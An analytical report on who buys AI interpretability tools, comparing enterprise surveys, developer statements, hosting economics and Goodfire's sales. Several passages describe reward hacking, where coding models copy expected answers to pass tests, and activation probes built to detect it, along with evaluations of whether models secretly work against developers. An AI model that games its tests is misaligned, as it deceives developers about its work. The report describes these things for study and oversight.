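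Anthropic partly addresses this with progress updates, short notes in which some Claude models report what they have just found and what they will do next, but customers receive only a summary of each note. Replacing a model is also harder in the middle of a long job. Anthropic lets only Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 read each other's encrypted reasoning, so a customer who switches from either one to a third model loses the reasoning behind the work so far.

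Disputes can also arise over why a model did something. In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna complained that he could log his coding agent's inputs, outputs and actions but could not produce the reasoning behind them from the files on his own computer. Similarly, if a bank faced a dispute over a refused mortgage, its audit trail might contain an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning about the applicant, which the bank had paid for but could not open.

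How much this matters depends on the dispute. A contract can settle who pays for a wrong refund without anyone knowing what caused it. If a rejected applicant alleges discrimination, the bank can compare refusal rates across groups, or change the applicant's details and rerun the case. But an applicant may be legally entitled to the reason for a particular refusal, which is the requirement Amodei had in mind. Neither test fully provides that reason, and the raw reasoning might not either.

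### Demand for a product that nobody offers

No frontier developer publicly lists separate prices for the same model with and without raw reasoning or access to activations. Because customers can't buy what isn't offered, low sales of such access are weak evidence of low demand.

Customers' one alternative is to use an open-weight model. OpenAI publishes some, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host them can return the full reasoning. VentureBeat thought Google's change created "a clear opening" for DeepSeek-R1 and similar models. But switching to an open-weight model also changes many other things, including quality, price and who runs the computers. If the bank values readable reasoning at £40,000 a year and the closed model's better answers at £100,000, it will buy the closed model. An outsider who looks only at its purchases will wrongly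 conclude that it doesn't value readable reasoning.

McCanna seems to be a customer of this kind. After complaining about Claude Code, he wrote that open-source models needed to improve faster, but he did not announce that he was leaving.

Forum complaints can overstate demand for readable reasoning, because posting takes little effort and the people who post are not a random sample of customers. Google could learn more by checking its own records to see whether developers who used to open the raw reasoning in AI Studio spent less on Gemini after it disappeared. Anthropic could check how many customers asked for Developer Mode and how much they offered to pay. Neither company has published such figures.

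## The case that AI developers and hosting companies are the main customers

A third view is that the main customers for interpretability are AI developers and other companies with similar access to models. Developers can read their models' activations and the raw reasoning they withhold from customers. A bank wants an assistant that works, but the developer that trained the assistant's model has to find out why it sometimes doesn't. A company that hosts models for other firms may have to detect when someone uses one to write malware.

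This view accepts much of the case for results and records, because it expects banks to buy good behaviour and leave the method to their suppliers. But it also expects those suppliers to often choose a method that uses the model's internals. Guide Labs is at a disadvantage here, because developers and hosts mostly want tools for the models they already have. A developer can attach a probe to a model halfway through training, but can't switch to a different architecture without redoing much of the work.

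### Finding faults during training

Developers use reinforcement learning for much of a model's later training. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For example, a model learning to write code might earn a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. If it finds a file with the expected answers and copies them, it passes without solving the problem, and training makes this behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking, more common.

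Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open-weight models on three common tests of AI agents. Its description of reward hacking seems broad, covering both copying a memorised solution and reasoning about hidden tests, which a conscientious programmer might also do. The share of attempts that would worry a developer may therefore be lower.

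The researchers then looked for a sign of reward hacking in the activations. They computed average activations for simple coding examples with cheating and for examples without it, then subtracted the second average from the first. If the averages were (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0, 1), and activations that closely matched this pattern would suggest cheating. To check what the real pattern meant, they looked at which passages of internet text activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use.

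A developer could use such a signal to pause a training run, or to find and fix the broken and impossible tasks that encourage cheating before the run continues. Suppose a run costs $1 million a day for 60 days, and the model starts learning to cheat from faulty tasks on day 10. If the developer notices on day 12, it loses two days of work, or $2 million, but if it notices only at the end, it may have to repeat 50 days, at a cost of $50 million. A $500,000 monitor would pay for itself on average if it had even a 1-in-96 chance of saving that $48 million difference.

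That calculation compares having the monitor with having no checks at all. A developer would already have tests and could read the model's reasoning, so the monitor is worth only what it adds to those checks. Goodfire, which sells such tools, also did this work on models that had already been trained. Its researchers are still studying whether pausing training runs and repairing tasks would stop a model from learning to cheat.

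Ai2, a non-profit that develops open models, described a related use in September 2026. Goodfire studied Ai2's preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. It traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that preserved the training's broader improvements. A bank that rents a finished model can't use this method because it has no training examples to remove. Goodfire could do the work because Ai2 publishes its training data and methods, so the project shows that the tool can help a developer, but not that a developer would pay for it.

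Developers also handle far more text than most of their customers. According to Goodfire, Anthropic's investigation of recent cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. Even at 2,000 tokens each, those transcripts would total nearly a trillion tokens. A bank with a few thousand conversations a month can ask employees to read a sample and use an LLM to judge the rest, so it gains much less from a cheaper way to search.

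### What frontier developers say they want

Anthropic mainly discusses interpretability in terms of safety. Its *Research* page describes the interpretability team's work as "a foundation for AI safety". In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, but over the past year has moved toward research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

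One reason for the change is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can still read their models' raw reasoning, but they worry that this won't be enough.

Lindsey also says that Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate unwanted behaviour and explain its causes to the public. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which a log of its actions doesn't record.

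Anthropic's legal structure may give its directors more room than most to fund this work without customer requests or expected sales, although they still have to consider its cost. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

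Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction a year before Lindsey's update. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to work out a network's mechanisms in full. The team now tries to solve problems directly "on the critical path to AGI going well", an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage over other researchers and judges progress by experimental results.

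Suppose the team wants to catch people who use Gemini for cyberattacks. A pragmatic researcher would start with the attacks and try several ways of detecting them, including some that explain very little about the model, while a more ambitious one might spend a year mapping how the model represents malicious code. The team had already reported disappointing results for SAEs on practical tasks. A developer that takes the pragmatic approach would be a demanding customer for an interpretability company, since it would drop a clever tool as soon as a simpler one worked.

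DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini gives another reason, which is that probes are cheaper to run than a second language model. Google runs Gemini for so many people that even a small saving on each message could be worth a lot. A bank that rents Gemini would gain from this only if Google passed the saving on.

OpenAI gave its most specific recent reasons in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026. It had invited four outside organisations, including Goodfire, to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and its models' alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developer intended. Goodfire's job was to monitor and debug training runs so that OpenAI's researchers could make "safety improvements".

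The table sorts these statements by the reasons they give, along with Amodei's essay and DeepMind's work on probes.

| Statement | Safety | Product quality | Cost | Sales to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 2025 essay | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's research page | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lindsey | Yes | No | No | No |
| Smith and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepMind's work on Gemini probes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
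| OpenAI on embedded assessments | Yes | Implied by debugging | No | No |

Sales come up in only one of the six statements, Amodei's essay, and only for two sentences. But most of the statements come from researchers or safety programmes, and a company would be more likely to put a sales argument in a pitch to customers. Safety and commercial reasons also overlap. A coding model that cheats on tests is both a safety problem and a worse product, so a developer that fixes the cheating may sell more without mentioning interpretability. The statements are therefore better evidence that developers have their own uses for these tools than that they don't care about revenue.

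### OpenAI and Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company. While employees tried to work out why, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, The Information reported in November. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, more than four times its $1.25 billion valuation from earlier in the year.

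The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the talks covered either an acquisition or a partnership. Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), who summarizes the reporting in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable another way. Neither company has published a detailed account of why the talks ended.

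The price is a poor measure of what OpenAI would pay for Goodfire's tools alone, because an acquisition would also have brought it a team of researchers who are hard to hire and taken a supplier away from its rivals. But the timing supports the view that developers are the main customers. OpenAI approached an interpretability company when it needed to explain its own models' behaviour, and the reports do not suggest that its customers had asked for readable models.

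OpenAI then chose Goodfire as an independent evaluator, without buying the company, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Two months before the November announcement, Altman had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR, which tests advanced models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

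Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They can also talk to the employees responsible for the work. This is far more access than any ordinary customer gets, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had started it and thought the partners credible, but agreed that it did not meet the pledge.

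Apollo Research has published the most detail about what evaluators may disclose. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. They plan two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

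Stricter rules apply to what employees tell the evaluators. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse the models' internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

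OpenAI probably wanted Goodfire's help. It may also have wanted the reputational benefit of outside scrutiny after a bad summer. Altman told a conference on the day of the announcement that an outside opinion on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable", NPR reported. This motive explains the invitations to Apollo and METR fairly well, since their value to the public depends on their independence. It explains Goodfire's role less well, because findings written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers do little to reassure anyone else.

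### Why companies that host models might buy

A developer that runs its own closed model can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it. If a criminal rents an open-weight model from an inference host and uses it to write malware, the requests pass through the host's computers, but the developer never sees them.

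Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, has argued that responsibility lies with whoever runs the computers. This is convincing as a claim about who is able to act. The host can block a request, close an account or attach a probe to the serving software. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune much of that training away. It is less certain that the host must pay for the damage, because that depends on the law and on contracts, and a host can write terms that make its customers responsible for how they use the model. Goodfire would also benefit if hosts accepted Balsam's argument, since those hosts would need monitors.

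Hosts can also spread the cost among their customers. Suppose building and maintaining a set of probes for one model costs $200,000 a year. A bank that ran the model alone would pay the whole amount, while a host with 200 customers on the same model could recover it by charging each of them $1,000. A small firm might accept that charge without knowing what a probe is, much as it pays for spam filtering as part of its email service.

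The saving shrinks if the host offers many models, because probes work only on the model they were trained for. At the same cost per model, a host with 30 models would need $6 million a year. It could monitor only the most popular ones, but a criminal might then choose one of the others. The host could instead use one small model to monitor the traffic to all 30, like the sidecar in Goodfire's work for Rakuten, but it would have to pay for the extra computation.

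Competition could lead hosts to add monitoring or to avoid it. Many hosts offer the same downloadable models and compete largely on price and speed, so one that adds a charge for monitoring may lose customers. Some firms also choose open-weight models because they don't want anyone to inspect their traffic. But hosts with the same models have few ways to stand out, and a bank might prefer one that detects leaks of personal data. The bank would be paying for a safer service, and the host would decide whether to use a probe, a filter or an LLM-as-judge to provide it.

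### Whether developers will build their own tools

Even if developers want access to internals more than anyone else does, they may not need to buy tools. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. They employ skilled researchers, already have the weights, and have good reason to keep outsiders away from those weights. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have large interpretability efforts, and DeepMind built its Gemini probes itself.

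Having so few customers limits the market for companies like Goodfire. If five developers would each pay $20 million a year for interpretability tools, an outside supplier can sell at most $100 million a year. If three of them build their own, only $40 million is left. With two customers, the supplier also has little power to set prices, since losing either one could cost it half its revenue.

An independent supplier can develop a method once and sell it to several competing developers. Suppose the research costs $30 million a year. Five developers working separately would spend $150 million between them. A supplier could spend $30 million on the research and $5 million adapting it to each developer's models, for a total of $55 million. If it charged each developer $15 million, it would make $20 million in profit, and each developer would pay half of what it would have spent alone.

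This depends heavily on how much it costs to adapt the method. If adaptation cost $25 million per developer, the supplier would spend $155 million, and the developers would do better to work separately. Probes and features are specific to one model, which favours in-house teams. But much of the expertise probably carries over from one model to another, including how to collect examples, design a probe and check that it isn't responding to something irrelevant. A supplier that has studied several companies' models may also recognise a fault that one developer is seeing for the first time.

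Rivals also have to trust the supplier. Accounting firms already audit competing companies under strict confidentiality rules, but a frontier model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire is encouraging because OpenAI gave Goodfire's researchers a role inside the company even though Anthropic has invested in Goodfire. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which suggests that it took the risk seriously and thought it could manage it.

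If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Anthropic and Google would probably have been reluctant to give Goodfire's staff access to their models. Goodfire's refusal to sell therefore makes commercial sense if it expects several developers to become customers. If they will all build their own tools instead, $5 billion would have been a very good price.

Customers might also pay for independence itself, because an in-house team can't credibly give an outside opinion. But a supplier that helps a developer debug its models may find it awkward to criticise those models in public, particularly if that developer provides half of the supplier's income. For Apollo, an evaluator, the right to explain how OpenAI limited its work partly addresses this problem. A supplier whose findings go mainly to the developer's researchers would need similar protection before outsiders could rely on its judgement.

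Smaller developers may be better customers than frontier developers. A company that trains a specialised model for medicine or finance has the weights and a training run to debug, but perhaps no interpretability researchers. There are many more such companies, and hiring a team would take up more of each one's budget. But they have less to spend, and some will manage with free software.

Unlike banks, developers choose their models' architectures. A frontier developer could adopt a readable architecture to make its training runs easier to debug, even if no customer asked for one. But developers have recently prioritised work on existing architectures. Anthropic's team is looking for results within 6 to 18 months, which leaves little time to prove a new architecture at frontier scale, and OpenAI has asked Goodfire to analyse the models it already trains. This could change if models keep getting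 better at solving problems without written reasoning and probes fail to keep up, because developers would then have their own reason to build models that are easier to read.

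## What enterprises say they want and what they spend money on

A bank that asks for more control over its AI might want to keep its customers' data on its own computers, be free to change suppliers, have a record of every refund, or read and alter the model's activations. Interpretability companies can sell the last of these, but they have little to offer a bank that only wants to control where its data is stored.

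Menlo Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz and Dataiku all survey executives about how they buy AI. Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz are venture capital firms. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Goodfire, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. Dataiku sells software for monitoring and governing models. None of the three reports how buyers rank access to a model's internals, so demand for it has to be inferred from answers to other questions.

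### How firms choose models

Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies with at least 50 employees for *2024* (2024), asking about their priorities in choosing AI applications. The most common were measurable value (30%) and understanding of the particular context of their work (26%). Only 1% mentioned price.

Price looked much more important when companies gave their reasons for switching language models. Security and safety came first at 46%, followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). These figures add up to far more than 100%, so respondents could evidently give several reasons. Many buyers may care about a criterion that few of them name as their top priority. This might be true of legibility, so its absence from the published rankings is only weak evidence that buyers don't care about it.

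In a smaller survey of 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large companies, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that performance mattered most. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had kept their existing model, and 11% had changed provider. One respondent's company had started with the open-weight models Llama and DeepSeek but moved all its production work to closed models because the open ones couldn't keep up.

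*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports Andreessen Horowitz's survey of 100 chief information officers. Buyers were giving security and cost more weight relative to accuracy and reliability than before, partly because they had come to take good performance for granted. One executive said that for most tasks all the models "perform well enough now", which made price more important.

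These answers fit the view that businesses want good results at a reasonable price, but they equally fit the view that AI developers are the main customers for interpretability.

### What executives meant by control

One survey came close to asking about legibility. In *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI*, Wang and Xu (2024) surveyed 70 business leaders for Andreessen Horowitz and interviewed dozens more. The leaders said they adopted open-source models mainly for control and customisation, far ahead of cost. Wang and Xu defined control as "security of proprietary data and understanding why models produce certain outputs".

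That definition combines the desire for control with the desire to understand a model's outputs. A bank that wanted to keep customers' records on its own computers would have chosen control even if it had no interest in how the model worked. Wang and Xu attributed the desire for control to sensitive uses and data security, and said nothing more about understanding outputs.

Buyers' later preferences help to separate the two wishes. In 2024, 46% of those surveyed preferred open-source models, and some companies aimed to split their use evenly between open and closed ones. Two years later, in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) found that over a third of 100 large companies preferred closed models, a share that had risen steadily since the first survey. Respondents gave three reasons: closed models were improving quickly, the companies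 had few AI specialists of their own, and, to the investors' surprise, they thought closed models were good for data security.

Executives came to trust developers with their data, and enthusiasm for open models faded. Closed models had not become easier to understand in the meantime, and Anthropic and Google had even started hiding their models' raw reasoning. If understanding outputs had been a large part of what executives meant by control, more of them would probably have stayed with open models.

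This comparison is rough, because Andreessen Horowitz did not survey the same group each time and did not choose its 2026 sample at random. Nearly 60% of the leaders it interviewed in 2024 also said their interest in using more open models depended on those models roughly matching closed ones in performance. Some may still want to understand their models but care more about getting better answers.

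The 2026 survey also suggests that a readable account of how a model reached its answer may be enough for many buyers, even if they can't check whether it matches the model's computation. Just over half of the executives surveyed said that reasoning models had sped up their adoption of AI, partly because of greater trust "through accuracy and explainability". Yet OpenAI, which received about 56% of these companies' spending on models, shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning.

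### Concern about explainability, and what firms do about it

Dataiku (2026) commissioned a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of these officers, 85% said that gaps in "traceability or explainability" had delayed or stopped AI projects before they reached production, and 70% expected new audit or explainability requirements within a year.

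A company counts toward the 85% if even one of its projects was delayed for this reason, so the figure is compatible with most projects avoiding such delays. Suppose every company has ten AI projects, about the number of possible uses that the average company in Menlo's 2024 survey had identified. If each project independently had a one-in-six chance of being delayed for this reason, about 84% of companies would report at least one such delay.

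The question also combines traceability and explainability, although a company can have the first without the second. Dataiku's *Decision 2 of 7* (2026) defines explainability as knowing what data informed a decision, what logic path it followed, which guardrails applied, who approved or intervened, and what changed over time. An audit trail can record all of these except perhaps the logic path, and for an agent even that might just mean the order in which it called its tools. So the survey is better evidence of demand for records than of demand for models with readable internals.

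Virtualization Review (2025) reported on an earlier Harris Poll survey of more than 800 senior data executives, which Dataiku commissioned in August 2025. Four in five thought an accurate but unexplainable decision was more dangerous than a wrong but traceable one. About half (52%) had delayed or blocked the use of AI agents because of worries about explainability, but only 19% always required agents to "show their work" before approving them.

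The worry seems sincere, since delaying a project costs money, but it doesn't seem strong enough to make most companies adopt a firm rule. Many also lack more basic information about their AI agents. In Dataiku's 2026 survey, 87% of chief information officers said that AI agents were already part of critical operations, but only 25% could fully see what all of those agents were doing in real time. A company that can't yet track what its agents do will probably buy a tool for that before it buys one for reading their activations.

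McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, found a similar gap for other risks. Its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations on which risks were relevant to them and which they were working to reduce. Inaccuracy (74%) and cybersecurity (72%) were the most common concerns, and in nearly every category, fewer organisations were working to reduce a risk than considered it relevant. Companies that worry about explainability but do little about it are therefore behaving normally, and their inaction doesn't show that the worry is fake.

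In the same survey, nearly 60% of respondents said that a lack of knowledge and training was the main obstacle to responsible AI practices. This suggests a problem for anyone who sells interpretability tools, because a company that struggles to train staff to review logs will find it even harder to hire someone who can interpret a sparse autoencoder.

In McKinsey's larger survey of 1,719 people, explainability was one of many risks that organisations said they were working on. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) compares the 6% of respondents whose companies gained most from AI with everyone else. The successful companies were working on more risks, and the report highlights large differences on two: attackers who use AI to exploit technical weaknesses, and AI systems that take unauthorised or unintended actions. Both risks concern what AI does, and companies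 can partly address them with permissions, approvals and ordinary security.

### Where the money goes

Companies can exaggerate their concern more easily than their spending. In their report *2025*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI that year, more than three times as much as the year before. They based the estimate on a survey of 495 American decision-makers and Menlo's model of the market.

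| What companies paid for | Estimated spending in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Applications, such as coding assistants and chatbots | $19 billion |
| Models, through developers' APIs | $12.5 billion |
| Infrastructure for training and adapting models | $4 billion |
| Software that stores, retrieves and organises data for models | $1.5 billion |

These estimates leave out chips and inference hosts' fees, so they miss much of what companies pay to run open-weight models. They are also going out of date quickly. S&P Global (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $44 billion by mid-May 2026, more than Menlo's figure for the whole market in 2025. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because annualised revenue projects a recent rate over a full year and includes every kind of customer, but spending on models has clearly grown very fast.

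Menlo gives no separate figure for logging, monitoring and governance software. It names LangChain, Braintrust and Judgment Labs as sellers of observability software, which records and tests what an AI system does while it runs. If Menlo counted their sales in the smallest category and observability made up that entire category, companies would have spent 12 cents on it for every dollar spent on model APIs. The true ratio under Menlo's definitions is probably much lower, because the category also has to cover databases and retrieval tools.

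Companies may value records even if they spend little on them, because storing text is cheap. If a bank's assistant handled a million conversations a month at 2,000 tokens each, the text would take up about eight gigabytes, which a cloud provider would store for well under a dollar a month. Software to search and protect the records would cost more, but the bank might get it from a supplier it already uses. Menlo reports that established infrastructure companies, including the monitoring company Datadog, benefited from AI spending in 2025.

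Some companies also write the software themselves. In McKinsey's August survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. A simple logging system seems like a good candidate for building in-house. Other spending goes on staff and procedures. McKinsey found that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI had stronger controls, but warned that companies can't just "buy and install" these capabilities.

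Tully and colleagues predicted that explainability and governance would "go mainstream" in 2026, and that companies such as Goodfire would become increasingly important to businesses. Deedy Das, one of the four authors, sits on Goodfire's board. They expected AI users to drive this demand and governments to ask for explainable decisions and audit logs. Their report cites no survey answers about what buyers want to inspect to support the prediction, and a company could provide audit logs without buying anything from Goodfire.

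### What an audit-trail product records

Companies buy products such as Dataiku's LLM Mesh for this purpose. Every request from a company's applications to the models they use passes through it. According to Dataiku, it logs each input, each output, the model version and the company policy that applied. It can also screen prompts and answers for safety, cost and quality before users see the answers.

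Like other audit trails, this log shows what a model wrote but not why. The product uses only a model's input and output text, so it works with both closed models such as GPT-5.5 and open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4.

Dataiku aims the LLM Mesh at large companies where several teams use different models and nobody has a full view of costs or rules. It says a quarter of the world's largest companies use its platform, but that figure covers everything Dataiku sells, not only the LLM Mesh. Dataiku's main argument for the product is that customers can switch models by changing a setting instead of rebuilding their applications.

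### How many firms can open up their models

Steering a model without its developer's help requires open weights. Menlo estimated that open models had 19% of the business market in 2024, 13% in mid-2025 and 11% at the end of 2025. Part of the drop from 13% to 11% could reflect the low price of open models, because the mid-2025 figure measures work done and the latest one approximates money spent. The share may have risen in 2026, as cheap open-weight models from China narrowed the gap with the best closed ones.

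Even so, 11% is a generous estimate of the share of business use that customers could have steered themselves in late 2025, because it includes companies that rent open models from a host or lack the engineers to do the work. Menlo's 2024 survey found that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of the models they used in production. A year later, Tully and colleagues reported that prompting was still the main way to customise a model and that fine-tuning was rare outside the most advanced teams.

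Andreessen Horowitz's 2025 survey helps explain why. Companies found that better prompts often worked as well as fine-tuning for much less money, and that they could reuse their prompts with a new model. Steered features, like fine-tuned weights, don't carry over. The larger companies that chose open models mostly wanted to run them on their own computers, for data security and compliance, or to fine-tune them for a particular task. Wang and colleagues did not mention wanting to look inside the model as a reason.

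Another obstacle is that most companies don't deal with a model directly. Tully and colleagues found that for 76% of their AI uses, businesses bought a finished product instead of building one. A retailer that buys a customer-service application usually leaves the choice of model to the application's maker, which also decides whether to use probes or steering. Application makers may therefore be better customers for these tools than the businesses they serve. They have engineers and a strong reason to improve one product. Andreessen Horowitz also notes in its 2026 survey report that startups often deploy fine-tuned open models, while large enterprises have moved away from fine-tuning. Menlo gives the example of Cursor, a coding company that built an in-house model on top of Qwen, an open-weight model from China.

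### Banks, insurers and hospitals

The customers Amodei and Guide Labs had most clearly in mind were regulated businesses, which may have a legal duty to explain their decisions. The best evidence about these businesses comes from British regulators, which don't sell AI or invest in companies that do.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses at financial firms, up from 17% in 2022 according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Yet 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% claimed a complete one, according to Insurance Business' *Generative AI poses governance dilemma for financial services, new report warns*. Insurers were the heaviest users, with 95% already using AI.

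The regulators repeated the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and about 100 firms completed it in full. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the Financial Times, reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier.

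Most of the firms surveyed relied on the supplier's word, even though banks have specialist risk teams and regulators who can ask difficult questions. This is evidence against the expectation that banks will insist on seeing inside their models. But the survey shows what firms settle for, which is not necessarily what they would choose if developers sold access to their models' activations.

Banks also manage the risk by limiting what AI can do. In the same survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

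These limits may hide some demand for inspection. Suppose a bank spends £2 million a year on employees who approve its assistant's refunds. If a probe made the assistant trustworthy enough to halve that work, the bank might pay up to £1 million a year for it. But the bank, and perhaps its regulator, would have to be convinced that the probe works. More thorough testing could also justify fewer approvals, and the bank would then buy whichever was cheaper.

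In its own statements, the financial industry often uses "control" to mean the ability to leave a supplier. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes a November paper from techUK, a trade association for technology companies, on how competition and choice among AI and cloud suppliers could help financial firms. The techUK paper's recommendations concern flexible purchasing, choice of supplier and technological sovereignty (roughly, not depending on foreign technology). A bank that could easily switch among five suppliers would have a lot of this kind of control, even if it understood none of their models.

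Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that respondents to a global survey of the financial industry still ranked lack of explainability among the top AI risks, alongside privacy, bias, hallucinations and unreliability. Regulators, firms and vendors differed noticeably on the main risks, so a vendor that relies on regulators' stated concerns could misjudge what firms will buy.

Hospitals spend much of their AI money on work where an explanation matters less. Tully and colleagues estimated that healthcare spent about $1.5 billion on specialised AI in 2025, including $600 million on scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. A doctor can check the notes against what the patient said a few minutes earlier and doesn't need to know how the model produced them. In Guide Labs' example, by contrast, a doctor wants to know why a model suggested a diagnosis.

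Hospitals may have started with paperwork because there is so much of it, since clinicians spend roughly an hour writing records for every five hours of care. Or they may be avoiding AI diagnosis because they can't inspect the models, as Amodei would predict. Spending figures alone can't show which explanation is right. Healthcare companies have also been slower than others to move from building AI applications to buying them. Andreessen Horowitz's 2025 survey report attributes this to concerns about data privacy and compliance, which being able to inspect a model would not necessarily resolve.

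### Purchasing data that would settle the point

Contracts would be better evidence of what enterprises want than another survey of their concerns. Banks, insurers and hospitals often send suppliers long questionnaires before they buy. Researchers could collect a few hundred questionnaires and count how many buyers ask for access to a model's internals and how many ask only for records and test results. They would also need the signed contracts, because buyers can ask for almost anything, and the requests they refuse to drop show much more about their priorities.

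A choice experiment could then measure how much buyers would pay for access. Researchers would show purchasing managers pairs of contracts for the same model, with identical accuracy, hosting and logs. One contract would cost more and include the right to read activations. If half of the managers chose access at a 5% higher price and only a tenth did at 10%, the median manager would value it at about 5% of the contract price. If the hosting differed, managers might choose a contract to protect their data, and researchers could again mistake this for a wish to understand the model. The researchers could also offer a warranty against errors at the same price as access and see which managers preferred.

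People spend hypothetical budgets more freely than real ones, so the best test would use actual sales. An inference host could offer probes to a thousand business customers at random prices and record who bought them and who renewed after a year. It could offer a second group an LLM-as-judge service that caught the same problems equally often. If customers paid more for the probes, the host could ask whether they valued the speed or the access to internals. If they paid the same for both, they probably wanted problems detected and didn't mind how.

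## What interpretability companies have sold, and to whom

A few companies have been trying to sell access to models' internals since 2024. Their sales should be better evidence of demand than survey answers, but the companies publish much more about their funding than about their revenue. Goodfire has the longest public record, and it has changed its main product more than once.

### From steering Llama to studying other people's models

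Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024 and announced a $7 million seed round that August. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) promised developers a view of their models' internal processes and precise control over them, which she compared to "brain surgery".

In December 2024, Goodfire released Ember, which let customers inspect and steer two Llama models through an API. Goodfire listed Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which tests models for harmful behaviour, among the early users. In one demonstration, Ember detected attempts to trick a model into a harmful answer and strengthened the model's feature for refusing. Another demonstration used only three features to classify the tone of financial news, with 75% accuracy.

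Goodfire charged little for Ember. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that the price was $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller Llama model and $1.90 for the larger one. Each organisation could process up to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that ran the larger model at this limit continuously for a month would have paid about $4,100, so Goodfire would have needed about 200 such customers to earn $10 million a year. It could have raised the limit for large customers, but most customers would have used far less than the limit allowed.

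Contrary also reported that the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling every month as hundreds of researchers used it. This growth probably started from a low base. If 300 researchers had each used ten million tokens a month, they would have paid at most $5,700 a month in total. The users were also researchers rather than the businesses that Goodfire's investors had in mind.

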